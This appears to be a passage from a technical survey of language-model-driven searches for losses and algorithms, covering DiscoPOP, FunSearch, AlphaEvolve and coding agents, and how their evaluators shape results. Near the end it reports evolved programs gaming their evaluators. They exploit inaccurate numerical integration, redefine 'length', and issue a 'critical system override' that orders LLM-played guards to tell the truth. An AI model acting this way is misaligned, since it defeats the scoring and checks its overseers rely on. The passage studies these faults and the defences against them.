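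DiscoPOP's advantage on AlpacaEval is larger but still uncertain. Its win rate was 13.21% and DPO's was 11.23%, each with a standard error of about one point. In the length-controlled comparison, Hugging Face's DPO model nearly matched DiscoPOP, with 14.73% against 14.78%. The advantage is clearest when each model is compared with the model as it was before preference training. DiscoPOP won 65.2% of those length-controlled comparisons, while the two DPO models won 63.3% and 59.9%, with standard errors below half a point.

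DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven losses on the search benchmark. Lu and colleagues singled it out afterwards for its unusual shape and its consistent results on the held-out tests. This was sensible, since the search score could not distinguish the candidates. But because they used the held-out results to choose the loss, those results no longer give an independent estimate of how good it is.

### Transfer between tests with the same grader

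GPT-4 or a later version of it graded MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the summaries. Good results on all three show that a loss works for different prompts and more than one kind of task, but not that another grader would give similar results. If GPT-4 scores a certain tone or layout higher, a loss that encourages that style will do well on all three tests, whether or not readers prefer it. Length control removes only one bias of this kind.

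The benchmarks have some support from human judgement. AlpacaEval's developers checked it against 20,000 human annotations, and its length-controlled scores have a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. But that correlation is across models of widely differing quality, and a grader that reliably ranks strong models above weak ones can still choose wrongly between near-identical ones. The models Lu and colleagues compared shared a starting point, a dataset and nearly all their training settings, and their scores differed by a point or two.

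The third held-out test used a separate sentiment classifier, rather than GPT-4, to score the results. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and measured how far each model moved from its starting point. For β between 0.025 and 0.1, models trained with DiscoPOP scored higher than those trained with DPO and moved less from their starting points. This is better evidence that the loss itself transfers, although the classifier measures only whether a review is positive.

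Alfano and colleagues searched for losses using preference pairs generated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the true reward is known, rather than using a language model as a grader. They argue that comparing preference losses on language models is expensive and noisy, and that judging which of two answers is better is inherently hard. They represented the loss as a small neural network. An evolutionary method produced 256 versions of the network's parameters at a time, trained an agent with each version, and scored the agent by its true reward over 100 attempts.

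The losses Alfano and colleagues found beat existing ones in the settings they targeted, such as datasets with some labels reversed. These losses kept training the model to favour the preferred behaviour well after it had become more likely than the rejected one. Alfano and colleagues used this observation to design a new loss by hand, which also beat the baselines in a language-model task. Their evaluator was more exact than GPT-4's grades but further from the intended use. Their search space was also narrower because its component functions could only increase, which rules out a dip like DiscoPOP's.

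### Failures at values of β the search never used

Every training run in the DiscoPOP search used β = 0.05, so F could not show whether a loss handled β properly or only worked at that value. Most of the seven selected losses did not handle it properly. In five, GPT-4's code used ρ somewhere without multiplying it by β, and PFL left β out altogether. Lu and colleagues corrected this after the search by adding the constant τ, which changes nothing at β = 0.05 but keeps the loss the same function of x at other values of β.

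The film-review test used the corrected losses with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 5. DiscoPOP failed at both ends. At β = 0.01 the model mostly wrote negative reviews, the opposite of what the training pairs rewarded. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was stuck in the local minimum. The width of the dip supports this explanation. The dip covers a fixed range of x, so it covers a wider range of ρ as β shrinks. It runs from about −2.4 to 1.4 at β = 0.05 and from about −11.9 to 7.2 at β = 0.01, so a model has to change its probabilities far more to escape it at the smaller β.

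At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and the model then produced only numerical errors. A larger β makes the dip span a narrower range of ρ and have steeper sides, which are 50 times steeper at β = 2.5 than at 0.05. Lu and colleagues think a very large gradient in this region may cause the failure, and suggest that capping the size of each gradient could prevent it.

An evaluator that trained each candidate at several values of β could have detected these problems during the search, but each score would have required several times as much compute. People who set up a search make this kind of trade-off when they decide which conditions F should cover. The proposer's code scores no higher for also working under other conditions.

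### Later searches for losses and learning rules

Several groups have since used language models to search for other parts of the training procedure, mostly with evaluators that don't use a language model as a grader. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) searched for a loss for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Without an extra loss term, the router tends to overuse some experts and underuse others.

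Their F was the final cross-entropy of a 556-million-parameter model plus a measure of how unevenly it used its 64 experts, and the search minimised the sum. Training was costly enough that they ran only 30 iterations. The search started from a standard balancing loss:

N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is how often the router selects expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability it assigns to that expert. This total can look balanced even when a few experts are hardly used. The discovered loss adds a term proportional to max(0, t − fᵢ), which is zero unless an expert's use falls below a small threshold t, and it strengthens the term in layers where the router concentrates on few experts.

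Lange and colleagues then trained a model of 2.7 billion parameters and tested it on seven benchmarks not used in the search. The new loss did better than the standard one at all three strengths they tried, most clearly at the highest. This is a stronger test than DiscoPOP's because the final benchmarks measure something different from F. They note that people must still write the objective and the evaluation, and that the objective must be numerical.

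Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, used the same benchmarks for the search and the final results. Their system, POISE, uses Gemini 3 Pro to rewrite GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and scores each against the group's average. F was a weighted average over six sets of mathematics problems, and the researchers evaluated 64 algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best algorithm raised the average from 47.8 to 52.5. One of its changes excludes badly formatted answers from the group statistics, so that a wrong answer no longer earns credit just for being well formatted.

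Xia and colleagues call these results held-out because the model was not trained on the test problems, but the search used the same average to choose which algorithms to build on. About 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained came from one competition, AIME 2025. With 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 13 of the 30 problems there, up from 8 (43.3%, up from 26.7%). The change to GRPO may well be useful, but a gain this concentrated needs checking on problems that did not influence the choice of algorithm.

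The researchers also added a goal in words, asking the system to favour algorithms that shorten the model's answers while preserving accuracy. Six of the ten resulting algorithms shortened the answers, and the best cut the average length by 29% while scoring 51.7.

The way an evaluator summarises a training run can matter as much as the tasks it uses. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson adapted REvolve, the reward search based on human votes, to evolve entire update rules, and replaced the votes with an automatic score. They barred the proposer from using several standard mechanisms, including learned estimates of future reward, to encourage unfamiliar designs. The score, F, took the best return reached at any point in each training run, normalised it, and averaged the results over five simulated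 control tasks with five runs on each.

An algorithm could therefore score well by reaching a good policy briefly and then losing it. The two best algorithms often did this, with performance dropping before training ended. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a learned estimate of future reward to one of them, results varied less between runs but the peaks were lower. On a simulated lunar landing task, for example, the average peak fell from 241 to 195. An evaluator based on peaks would reject that change even if a user cared more about reliability.

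Of the five tasks outside the search, the same algorithm scored far higher than PPO at swimming (248 against 95) and far lower at two-legged walking (1,604 against 3,163). The researchers describe their discoveries as new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new kinds of update.

A proposer that stays close to known methods can also produce losses that transfer well. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a DiscoPOP-style search in which o3-mini modified part of PPO's loss. F was the return on either a simulated four-legged robot or a set of small video games. These losses did worse than neural-network losses on the tasks used for the search, but better than all the alternatives on unfamiliar tasks. They closely resembled PPO, which people had already developed to work on many problems, so some of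 this transfer probably came from PPO rather than from F.

The same search failed badly when Goldie and colleagues used it to find an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that took many unfamiliar inputs. They could not apply the search to one type of algorithm because they had no suitable program to start from. They ran each search only once, so the comparison is rough.

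Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team with some of the same members, directly tested whether discoveries carry over to new datasets. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* introduced DiscoBench, in which an agent writes losses, optimisers and other components in 14 areas of machine learning. The agent can run experiments on one group of datasets but is evaluated on others that it never sees. Three open-weight models from 2025 all received lower Elo ratings than the standard components their code was meant to replace. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, was 98 points behind on the datasets it could use and 146 behind on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting to the search. Some programs failed on the hidden datasets because the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of the datasets it had seen.

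Goldie and colleagues found that a wider range of practice tasks led to better instructions for an agent. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly rewrite DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions based on its results, including those on hidden datasets. On the hidden datasets of new tasks from familiar areas, DeepSeek-V3.2 later rated 965 when its instructions had been refined on one practice task and 1,067 when they had been refined on 30. Its ratings on the datasets it could experiment with showed no such trend, so an evaluation limited to those would have missed the improvement.

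## Programs evolved against a user's scoring code: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DiscoPOP's search had to rely on noisy scores, but many problems in mathematics and computing have exact ones. For example, counting the points in a set and checking that they obey a rule is easy, even when experts have spent decades looking for a larger set. Google DeepMind built FunSearch and then AlphaEvolve for such problems, and also applied them to practical problems where the score is only an estimate. In both systems, the user writes the evaluator as ordinary code.

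### One evolved function in a fixed skeleton

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position. Sums wrap around after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0. With n = 2 there are nine possible lists, and the largest cap set contains four of them. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to n = 6. At n = 8 there are 6,561 lists and far too many possible sets for a computer to try.

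Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch an "evaluate" function, which scores a finished set by its size, and a skeleton program that builds the set. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The language model can edit only the function that assigns priorities, which at first gives every list the same number. Any priority function that runs therefore produces a valid cap set. A skeleton limits which programs the search can find, but the results were better with one because the model didn't have to recreate parts that people already knew how to write.

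FunSearch keeps its archive in separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. To request a new program, it draws two programs from the same island and puts them in the prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1. The language model then completes an empty version 2. The draw favours high scores and, among programs with identical scores, short code. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the top program of a surviving island. The preference for short code is the only part of this selection that doesn't come from the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think a bias towards concise programs explains why FunSearch works on very large problems. In one case, a few lines of code generated a set of 237,984 vectors.

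In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. One success would have been enough to establish the result, because anyone can check the 512 lists. With a noisy evaluator, four successes in 140 runs could easily be luck.

People still shaped the search between runs. On the related problem of how fast the largest cap set grows with n, FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate per dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program behind this result and noticed that it handled its 12 coordinates in four groups of three, with a symmetry inside each group. They restricted the next search to sets with this symmetry, which made higher dimensions manageable, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The true rate is still very uncertain, since the best upper bound they cite is 2.756.

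FunSearch's other main test was online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. The evolved function ranks the bins for each new item. The search started from "best fit", a common rule that picks the fullest bin with enough room. The evaluator measured average performance on a sample of generated problems, so a program could score well by suiting that sample. To check for this, Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the result on four standard datasets that the search had not used. On the dataset with the fewest items, FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit. On the dataset with the most items, it used 2.47% more, compared with 4.94% for best fit, although the search had used only problems of the smallest size. FunSearch's rule picks the fullest bin only if the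 item fits very tightly, and otherwise leaves a larger space that a later item can fill.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial improvement, and a program skeleton with one part to evolve. They excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to score progress towards a proof.

### From one function to a whole program

AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, can edit much more of a program and use much slower evaluators. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems like this:

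| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores per candidate | One | One or several |

The user puts a comment at the start and end of each block of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. Everything outside these blocks stays fixed, including the user's scoring function, h, which runs the program and returns a dictionary of named numbers, all of which AlphaEvolve tries to maximise. For an image classifier, the dictionary might contain its accuracy and a measure based on its loss.

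Scoring one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so the user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty. A new program goes on to the next test only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve stores the scored programs in a database that combines islands with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind.

Novikov and colleagues found that adding other scores often improved the main one, even when the user cared only about that one. They suggest that programs that excel on different scores tend to have different structures, which gives the language model more varied examples to work from. A user can also have a language model grade programs on qualities such as simplicity and add those grades to the scores.

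The team applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. In many of them, each candidate was a search program that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

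### An evolved loss for multiplying matrices

AlphaEvolve's most famous result came from a search in which it rewrote a loss function. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks and using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

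Additions don't count towards this total because the method is meant for large matrices, where each "number" is itself a block. Multiplying two blocks takes far more computation than adding them.

Every method of this type has the form

AB = Σ Lₛ(A) · Rₛ(B) · Pₛ, for s = 1 to r

Each Lₛ is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and each Rₛ is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Computing their product takes one multiplication, and the matrix Pₛ determines how much of that product to add to each entry of the answer. The number of terms, r, is the number of multiplications. A method with r = 48 consists of 2,304 weights that make the formula true for all A and B.

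A numerical optimiser cannot reduce the count r in small steps, because r is a whole number and a set of weights that is slightly wrong is not a method. AlphaEvolve therefore started from a standard program that fixes r, chooses random weights, and adjusts them to reduce a loss, the squared difference between what the weights compute and true matrix multiplication. In the notation used earlier, R is this program including its loss, A runs it, and F is based on the smallest r for which the program finds a method.

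F also included the share of random starting points that reached this smallest r, so the score could improve even before r fell to a lower whole number. The evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer to avoid counting near misses. Novikov and colleagues also asked for nearly whole weights in the prompt.

The white paper prints one set of changes that AlphaEvolve made to the program, which took 15 successive edits. The new loss has the form

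loss = E + w·D + v·M

- E is the old squared error, but with random noise added to the target.
- D is the average distance of the weights from integers and half-integers. Its strength w starts at zero and rises during the run, with a dip towards the end of each quarter.
- M is the average squared size of the weights, so the term penalises large ones.

Before computing D and M, the program also replaces some weights with random values. According to a comment in the code, this encourages exploration.

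The old loss was equally low for any exact method, including methods that would stop being exact once their weights were rounded. The D term directs the optimiser towards weights that the evaluator will accept. The M term and the noise have no counterpart in F and are useful only if they help the optimiser find a method. The new loss is a discovered objective in the same sense as Eureka's rewards, and the outer target stayed the same.

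The code for D appears to contain a mistake. For each complex weight, it measures how far the real and imaginary parts are from the nearest half-integer, then uses the smaller distance. A weight of 0.5 + 0.3i therefore counts as exactly on a half-integer. A separate integer term in D partly compensates for this.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply complex matrices using 48 multiplications and improved the best known count for 13 other matrix sizes. The new loss was only part of the reason. AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues let it edit only the loss than when it could also change the optimiser, the starting weights and the rest of the program.

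The rounding makes the outer target narrower than the intended goal. For instance, an exact method with 47 multiplications would fail if some of its weights were thirds. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in a list of unsolved problems, Epoch AI asks for the same kind of method but accepts a much wider range of exact weights, including complex algebraic numbers.

### The record since 2025

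In August 2026 Epoch AI still listed multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem, and an online catalogue at the University of Lille gives 48 as the best count. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

Whether AlphaEvolve was the first to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications depends on which methods count. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method published by Shmuel Winograd in 1968 uses the same number. But Winograd's method requires a × b to equal b × a, which need not hold when a and b are blocks of a larger matrix, so it can't be reused on larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues mention such methods in a footnote and exclude them. A closer precedent is a complex-valued method that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, which Dumas, Pernet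 and Sedoglavic (2026) call a "previous similar result" in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*.

Other researchers have improved the 48-multiplication method in ways that AlphaEvolve's evaluator did not measure. A month after the announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues (2026) then reduced the growth of rounding errors. For matrices of size n, their error bound grows as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their earlier version. The 2026 version needs 284 additions and other simple operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that needs 204.

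For very large matrices, the more important record is the lowest exponent, which describes how the number of steps grows with matrix size. Recursively applying a 4 × 4 method with r multiplications to n × n matrices takes a number of steps that grows as n to the power log₄ r. This exponent is about 2.807 for r = 49 and 2.792 for r = 48. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out OpenAI's AI-generated algorithm, which has an exponent of 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November with a partly machine-checked proof that no method has a lower exponent. Even if the proof holds, the 4 × 4 record would stay open, because the result would imply only that a 4 × 4 method that can be applied recursively needs at least 23 multiplications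 (4^2.25 is about 22.6).

### A simulator as the evaluator

Google also used an early version of AlphaEvolve to assign computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if much of its processor capacity is free, so that capacity goes to waste. The evolved function gives each suitable machine a score, and the scheduler uses this score, among other objectives, to choose one. AlphaEvolve arrived at

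score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would take half of each scores −3. One that would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25. The formula therefore favours machines where the job uses both resources in balance, which makes it less likely that one will run out while the other sits idle.

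Nobody can prove that such a formula is best the way one can verify a method for multiplying matrices. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and future workloads could differ. Novikov and colleagues therefore tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not seen, where it beat the one in use. After Google deployed the formula across all its data centres, measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. An error in the formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it, because the scheduler rules out those machines first.

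In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication routine by an average of 23%. Google uses the routine to train its Gemini models, and the speedup cut their total training time by 1%.

### People define "what", the system works out "how"

A diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper divides the work between a person who defines "What?" and a system that figures out "How?". The person supplies the scoring code, a starting program and, optionally, background knowledge. The researchers also contributed to the "how" by putting their own ideas into the starting program, which improved AlphaEvolve's results for some matrix sizes. Choosing the "what" also took expertise. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, and advised on how to present them to the system.

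Novikov and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is its need for an automated evaluator. They note that people can write one for many problems in mathematics and computing, but only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. They left out tasks that need experiments done by hand.

Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to outside customers in December 2025, and those customers also provide the scoring code. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, where they used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption code on Google's own chips. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow.

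The evaluator rejected any candidate that failed tests of correctness or security, because a program can be fast by computing the wrong answer or weakening the encryption. It scored the rest by their measured running time. One test encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve made a central operation in one encryption scheme 2.5 times as fast, and two operations in another 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single gain came from deleting a conversion between number formats that was unnecessary for the data.

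These tests cover only a sample of inputs, so a person reviews the best program before it enters the software library. Gorantala and colleagues say a program could in principle replace this review by checking that the old and new code always behave the same, but that this is an unsolved research problem.

### Evolving the search strategy

AlphaEvolve already lets the language model suggest changes to its own prompts, but people set the rules for choosing which past programs to build on. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) makes these rules part of the search. An inner loop evolves solutions as usual. When progress stalls, an outer loop uses a language model to write a new strategy, which determines which earlier programs go into the prompt and whether the prompt calls for a small refinement, a new design or a change of any kind.

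EvoX scores each strategy by what happens to the best solution while the strategy is in use:

J = (s₁ − s₀) · log(1 + s₀) / √W

Here s₀ and s₁ are the best scores at the start and end of a period of W evaluations. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting score, where improvement is usually harder. Both scores come from the user's evaluator, which EvoX never changes. That evaluator therefore determines which solutions and which search strategies survive.

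Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on nearly 200 tasks, and it beat earlier open systems on most of them when all were limited to 100 iterations. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of the others. Its gains over AlphaEvolve's published results in mathematics were tiny, such as 2.636 compared with 2.635 on a circle-packing problem.

### General coding agents as rivals

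By late 2026 it was less clear that this kind of search needed a fixed loop. A general coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, can read a program, decide what to change, run its own tests and continue from the results. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such agents with OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and ReEvo, which evolves one part of a program that a person has chosen.

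In the main experiments, each system tried to improve a solver written by experts. One solver scheduled jobs on a series of machines, and another looked for the shortest tour of tens of thousands of cities. The table shows how far the solvers' solutions were from the best known ones on problems larger than any the systems could use during development.

| Solver | Language model | Job scheduling gap (%) | Shortest tour gap (%) |
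|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solver | – | 2.053 | 2.2405 |
| Expert solver, one setting changed | – | – | 0.0143 |
| ReEvo | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.935 | – |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.910 | 0.0412 |
| Coding agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.077 | 0.0203 |
| Coding agent | Kimi K3 | 0.694 | 0.0144 |
| Coding agent | GLM-5.3 | 0.451 | 0.0511 |
| Coding agent (Codex) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.530 | 0.0734 |

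With the same language model, OpenEvolve did better on scheduling and the coding agent did better on tours. On a third problem, cutting glass sheets with little waste, OpenEvolve didn't improve on the expert solver, while the agent improved on it slightly on the development problems. Lv and colleagues ran the finished solvers many times, but those repeats don't measure how much the results would vary if a system developed its solver again, so the comparison doesn't establish which approach is better in general. Some agents clearly beat OpenEvolve on scheduling, but they used other language models.

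The tour results also show how much a comparison depends on its baseline. All the systems greatly improved on the expert solver as supplied, but just reducing that solver's population setting from 300 to 100 gave a smaller average gap than any of them achieved. Agents that had to write a solver from scratch beat the human-written solvers on scheduling, but fell far behind mature solvers on tours and two of the industrial problems.

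The agents had much more freedom than AlphaEvolve's proposer, but they could not edit the evaluation tools or see the final test problems. Codex with GPT-6 Astra wrote a tour solver that had the smallest average gap of all on the development problems but the largest of the four agents on the test problems. Most of its total gap on the test problems came from the two largest, which had about 44,000 and 48,000 cities. No development problem had more than 19,402 cities, so the development score could not have revealed this weakness.

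## What makes a goal gradable by machine

AlphaEvolve's users have to turn a goal into scoring code before a search can start, and this works much better for some goals than for others. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports both successes and failures from trying the system on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems and improved on it in several. The team's experience and Google's advice to customers suggest five conditions for a machine-gradable goal: scoring must work without a person, take little compute, give partial credit, be repeatable, and be hard to satisfy by unintended means.

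### A score that needs no person

One of the 67 problems asks for as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid, with no three forming an isosceles triangle. A program can check every triple and count the points, so nobody has to judge a candidate. The previous record was 110. The researchers who set it had guessed that 112 was possible, but many months of attempts had not produced such a set. AlphaEvolve found a 112-point set in a few days, with advice from Georgiev and colleagues about its likely symmetry.

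A program can't check infinitely many cases one by one. AlphaEvolve, for example, looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a geometry where coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. The evaluator measured each construction for many large primes, but the mathematicians wanted a construction that works for infinitely many. They asked Deep Think, another Google system, for proofs, and in four and five dimensions they had to check those proofs by hand.

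AlphaEvolve could often search for only one side of a bound, because a single example can't prove the other side. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere, which proves that the maximum is at least 593. The best known upper bound is 868, and lowering it requires an argument about every possible arrangement. For Kakeya sets, the goal is to find the smallest set, so an example gives an upper bound and a lower bound requires an argument about every possible set.

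### Cheap enough to compute thousands of times

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes or less, with slower tests reserved for promising candidates.

A computer can quickly score candidate solutions to one problem from the design of communication networks, but only if the candidates are small. Each candidate is a pair of lists of m numbers, and the evaluator scores it by trying all 2^m combinations of m two-way choices. AlphaEvolve's best lists have 15 numbers each, so scoring them takes 32,768 trials, which a computer finishes almost at once. These lists raised the known lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119. Scoring lists of 40 numbers would take about a trillion trials.

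When a score takes too long to compute, people may replace it with a faster one that measures something else. Another of the 67 problems concerns the highest peak of certain wave patterns on a sphere. Peaks are slow to compute, so Georgiev and colleagues began with a kind of average that has an exact formula. A pattern can score well on that average and still have a high peak.

### Partial credit

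The touching-cylinders problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. An obvious evaluator would count the cylinders that touch. But if a change narrows the gap between two cylinders from 1 to 0.001, the count stays the same, so the search gets no signal of progress.

Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues therefore minimised

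L = Σ (2 − dᵢⱼ)², summed over all pairs

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j. This continuous score falls whenever a pair moves closer to touching, and they report that it made the search faster and more successful. In two hours AlphaEvolve reduced L to about 10⁻²³, close enough for known methods to turn the arrangement into a proof. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven cylinders can touch, using months of computing.

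With eight cylinders, L never fell below 0.003. The cause is probably the problem itself rather than the search, because eight cylinders have 28 pairs that must touch but only 26 adjustable quantities. Seven cylinders have 21 pairs and 22 adjustable quantities. The score measures how close the search came, but it can't prove that eight is impossible.

Partial credit can also mislead. A mathematician studied by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The search stalled because the score was too sparse to show whether a new idea was getting closer to a solution. The mathematician considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". An AlphaEvolve team member suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through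 incomplete solutions while complete ones still scored higher.

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* shows how to add partial credit safely when a program plays matches against opponents:

score = matches won + w · (points scored / points possible), with w < 1

The second term separates programs that have won the same number of matches. It is always below 1, so no number of points can make up for a lost match.

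### The same score every time

Google Cloud also wants the evaluator to give the same candidate the same score every time. The isosceles-triangle check already does this, and a simulation can do it with fixed random seeds.

Georgiev and colleagues showed that an unreliable evaluator can underrate a good solution. They had AlphaEvolve write programs that find a prize by questioning three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies, and one who is truthful only about a certain door. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win the top prize of $110 every time if the guards followed the rules, but it scored an average of only $83 because the models could not reliably answer the strategy's convoluted questions.

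Later programs asked the questions more simply, then began to manipulate the guards. The winning program announced a "critical system override" and ordered each guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. Because the guards were unreliable, the evaluator ranked a trick above a correct solution.

### Hard to satisfy by unintended means

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. In the first problem they attempted, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, and the evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and received an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes,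 because a program can calculate their overlaps exactly.

In the cylinder problem, the calculation becomes unreliable when two cylinders are almost parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to fall inside a box 100 units wide. In a guessing game, a language model was given a secret function and was supposed to answer only simple questions about it. AlphaEvolve produced programs that phrased questions so that the reply contained the formula, and the researchers had to limit the model to answering "yes" or "no". A participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues saw a program define a new type of list with a different meaning of "length".

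Sometimes the evaluator works as written, but the search drifts towards trivial solutions. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. A search can nearly satisfy this by moving some vertices very close together. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by dividing the error by the square of the shortest side, so polygons with tiny sides score badly.

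Guarding against such shortcuts can conflict with giving partial credit. *Quantify the optimization target* advises users to fail every incorrect program, however fast it is, and calls this the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because the search can build on a near miss. A sensible compromise would be to give partial credit only for tests that measure progress and fail any program that breaks a rule meant to block a shortcut.

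### The human work behind an evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but by then they knew the system well. Bäuerle and colleagues report that Google's in-house experts spent "many months" discovering which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For example, they learned to ask for a time-limited search program rather than an arrangement of spheres.

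The team built this knowledge into an assistant that drafts the evaluator and a critique agent that looks for known loopholes before a run. Even with both tools, the 11 outside mathematicians often ran a short experiment, found a flaw and started again. One said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". The critique agent caught many familiar problems, but new ones kept appearing during the searches.

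Some evaluators also need careful mathematics. One problem asks for the largest solid "sofa" that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator carved away every part of the sofa that would leave the corridor. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the researchers wrote their own check using a cloud of points. This check guaranteed that the sofa's volume was at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the best earlier design.

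*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes *Universal Verifier*, a system that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. It agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. When an AI agent tried to build such a verifier, it reached 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time an expert would take, but it had trouble finding the design decisions that brought the largest gains.

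### Which uses qualify for AlphaEvolve

Reporting on AlphaEvolve's general release in July 2026, InfoQ (2026) warned that teams must build an evaluator that captures every property they care about. Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* sets out which uses are suitable:

| Question | Possible good fit | Not a fit |
|---|---|---|
| What does the user want to improve? | The performance of code, or a mathematical solution that a program can describe | Protein structures, genomic data, images or video |
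| How many designs are possible? | Exponentially many, or no limit | A narrow, well-defined set |
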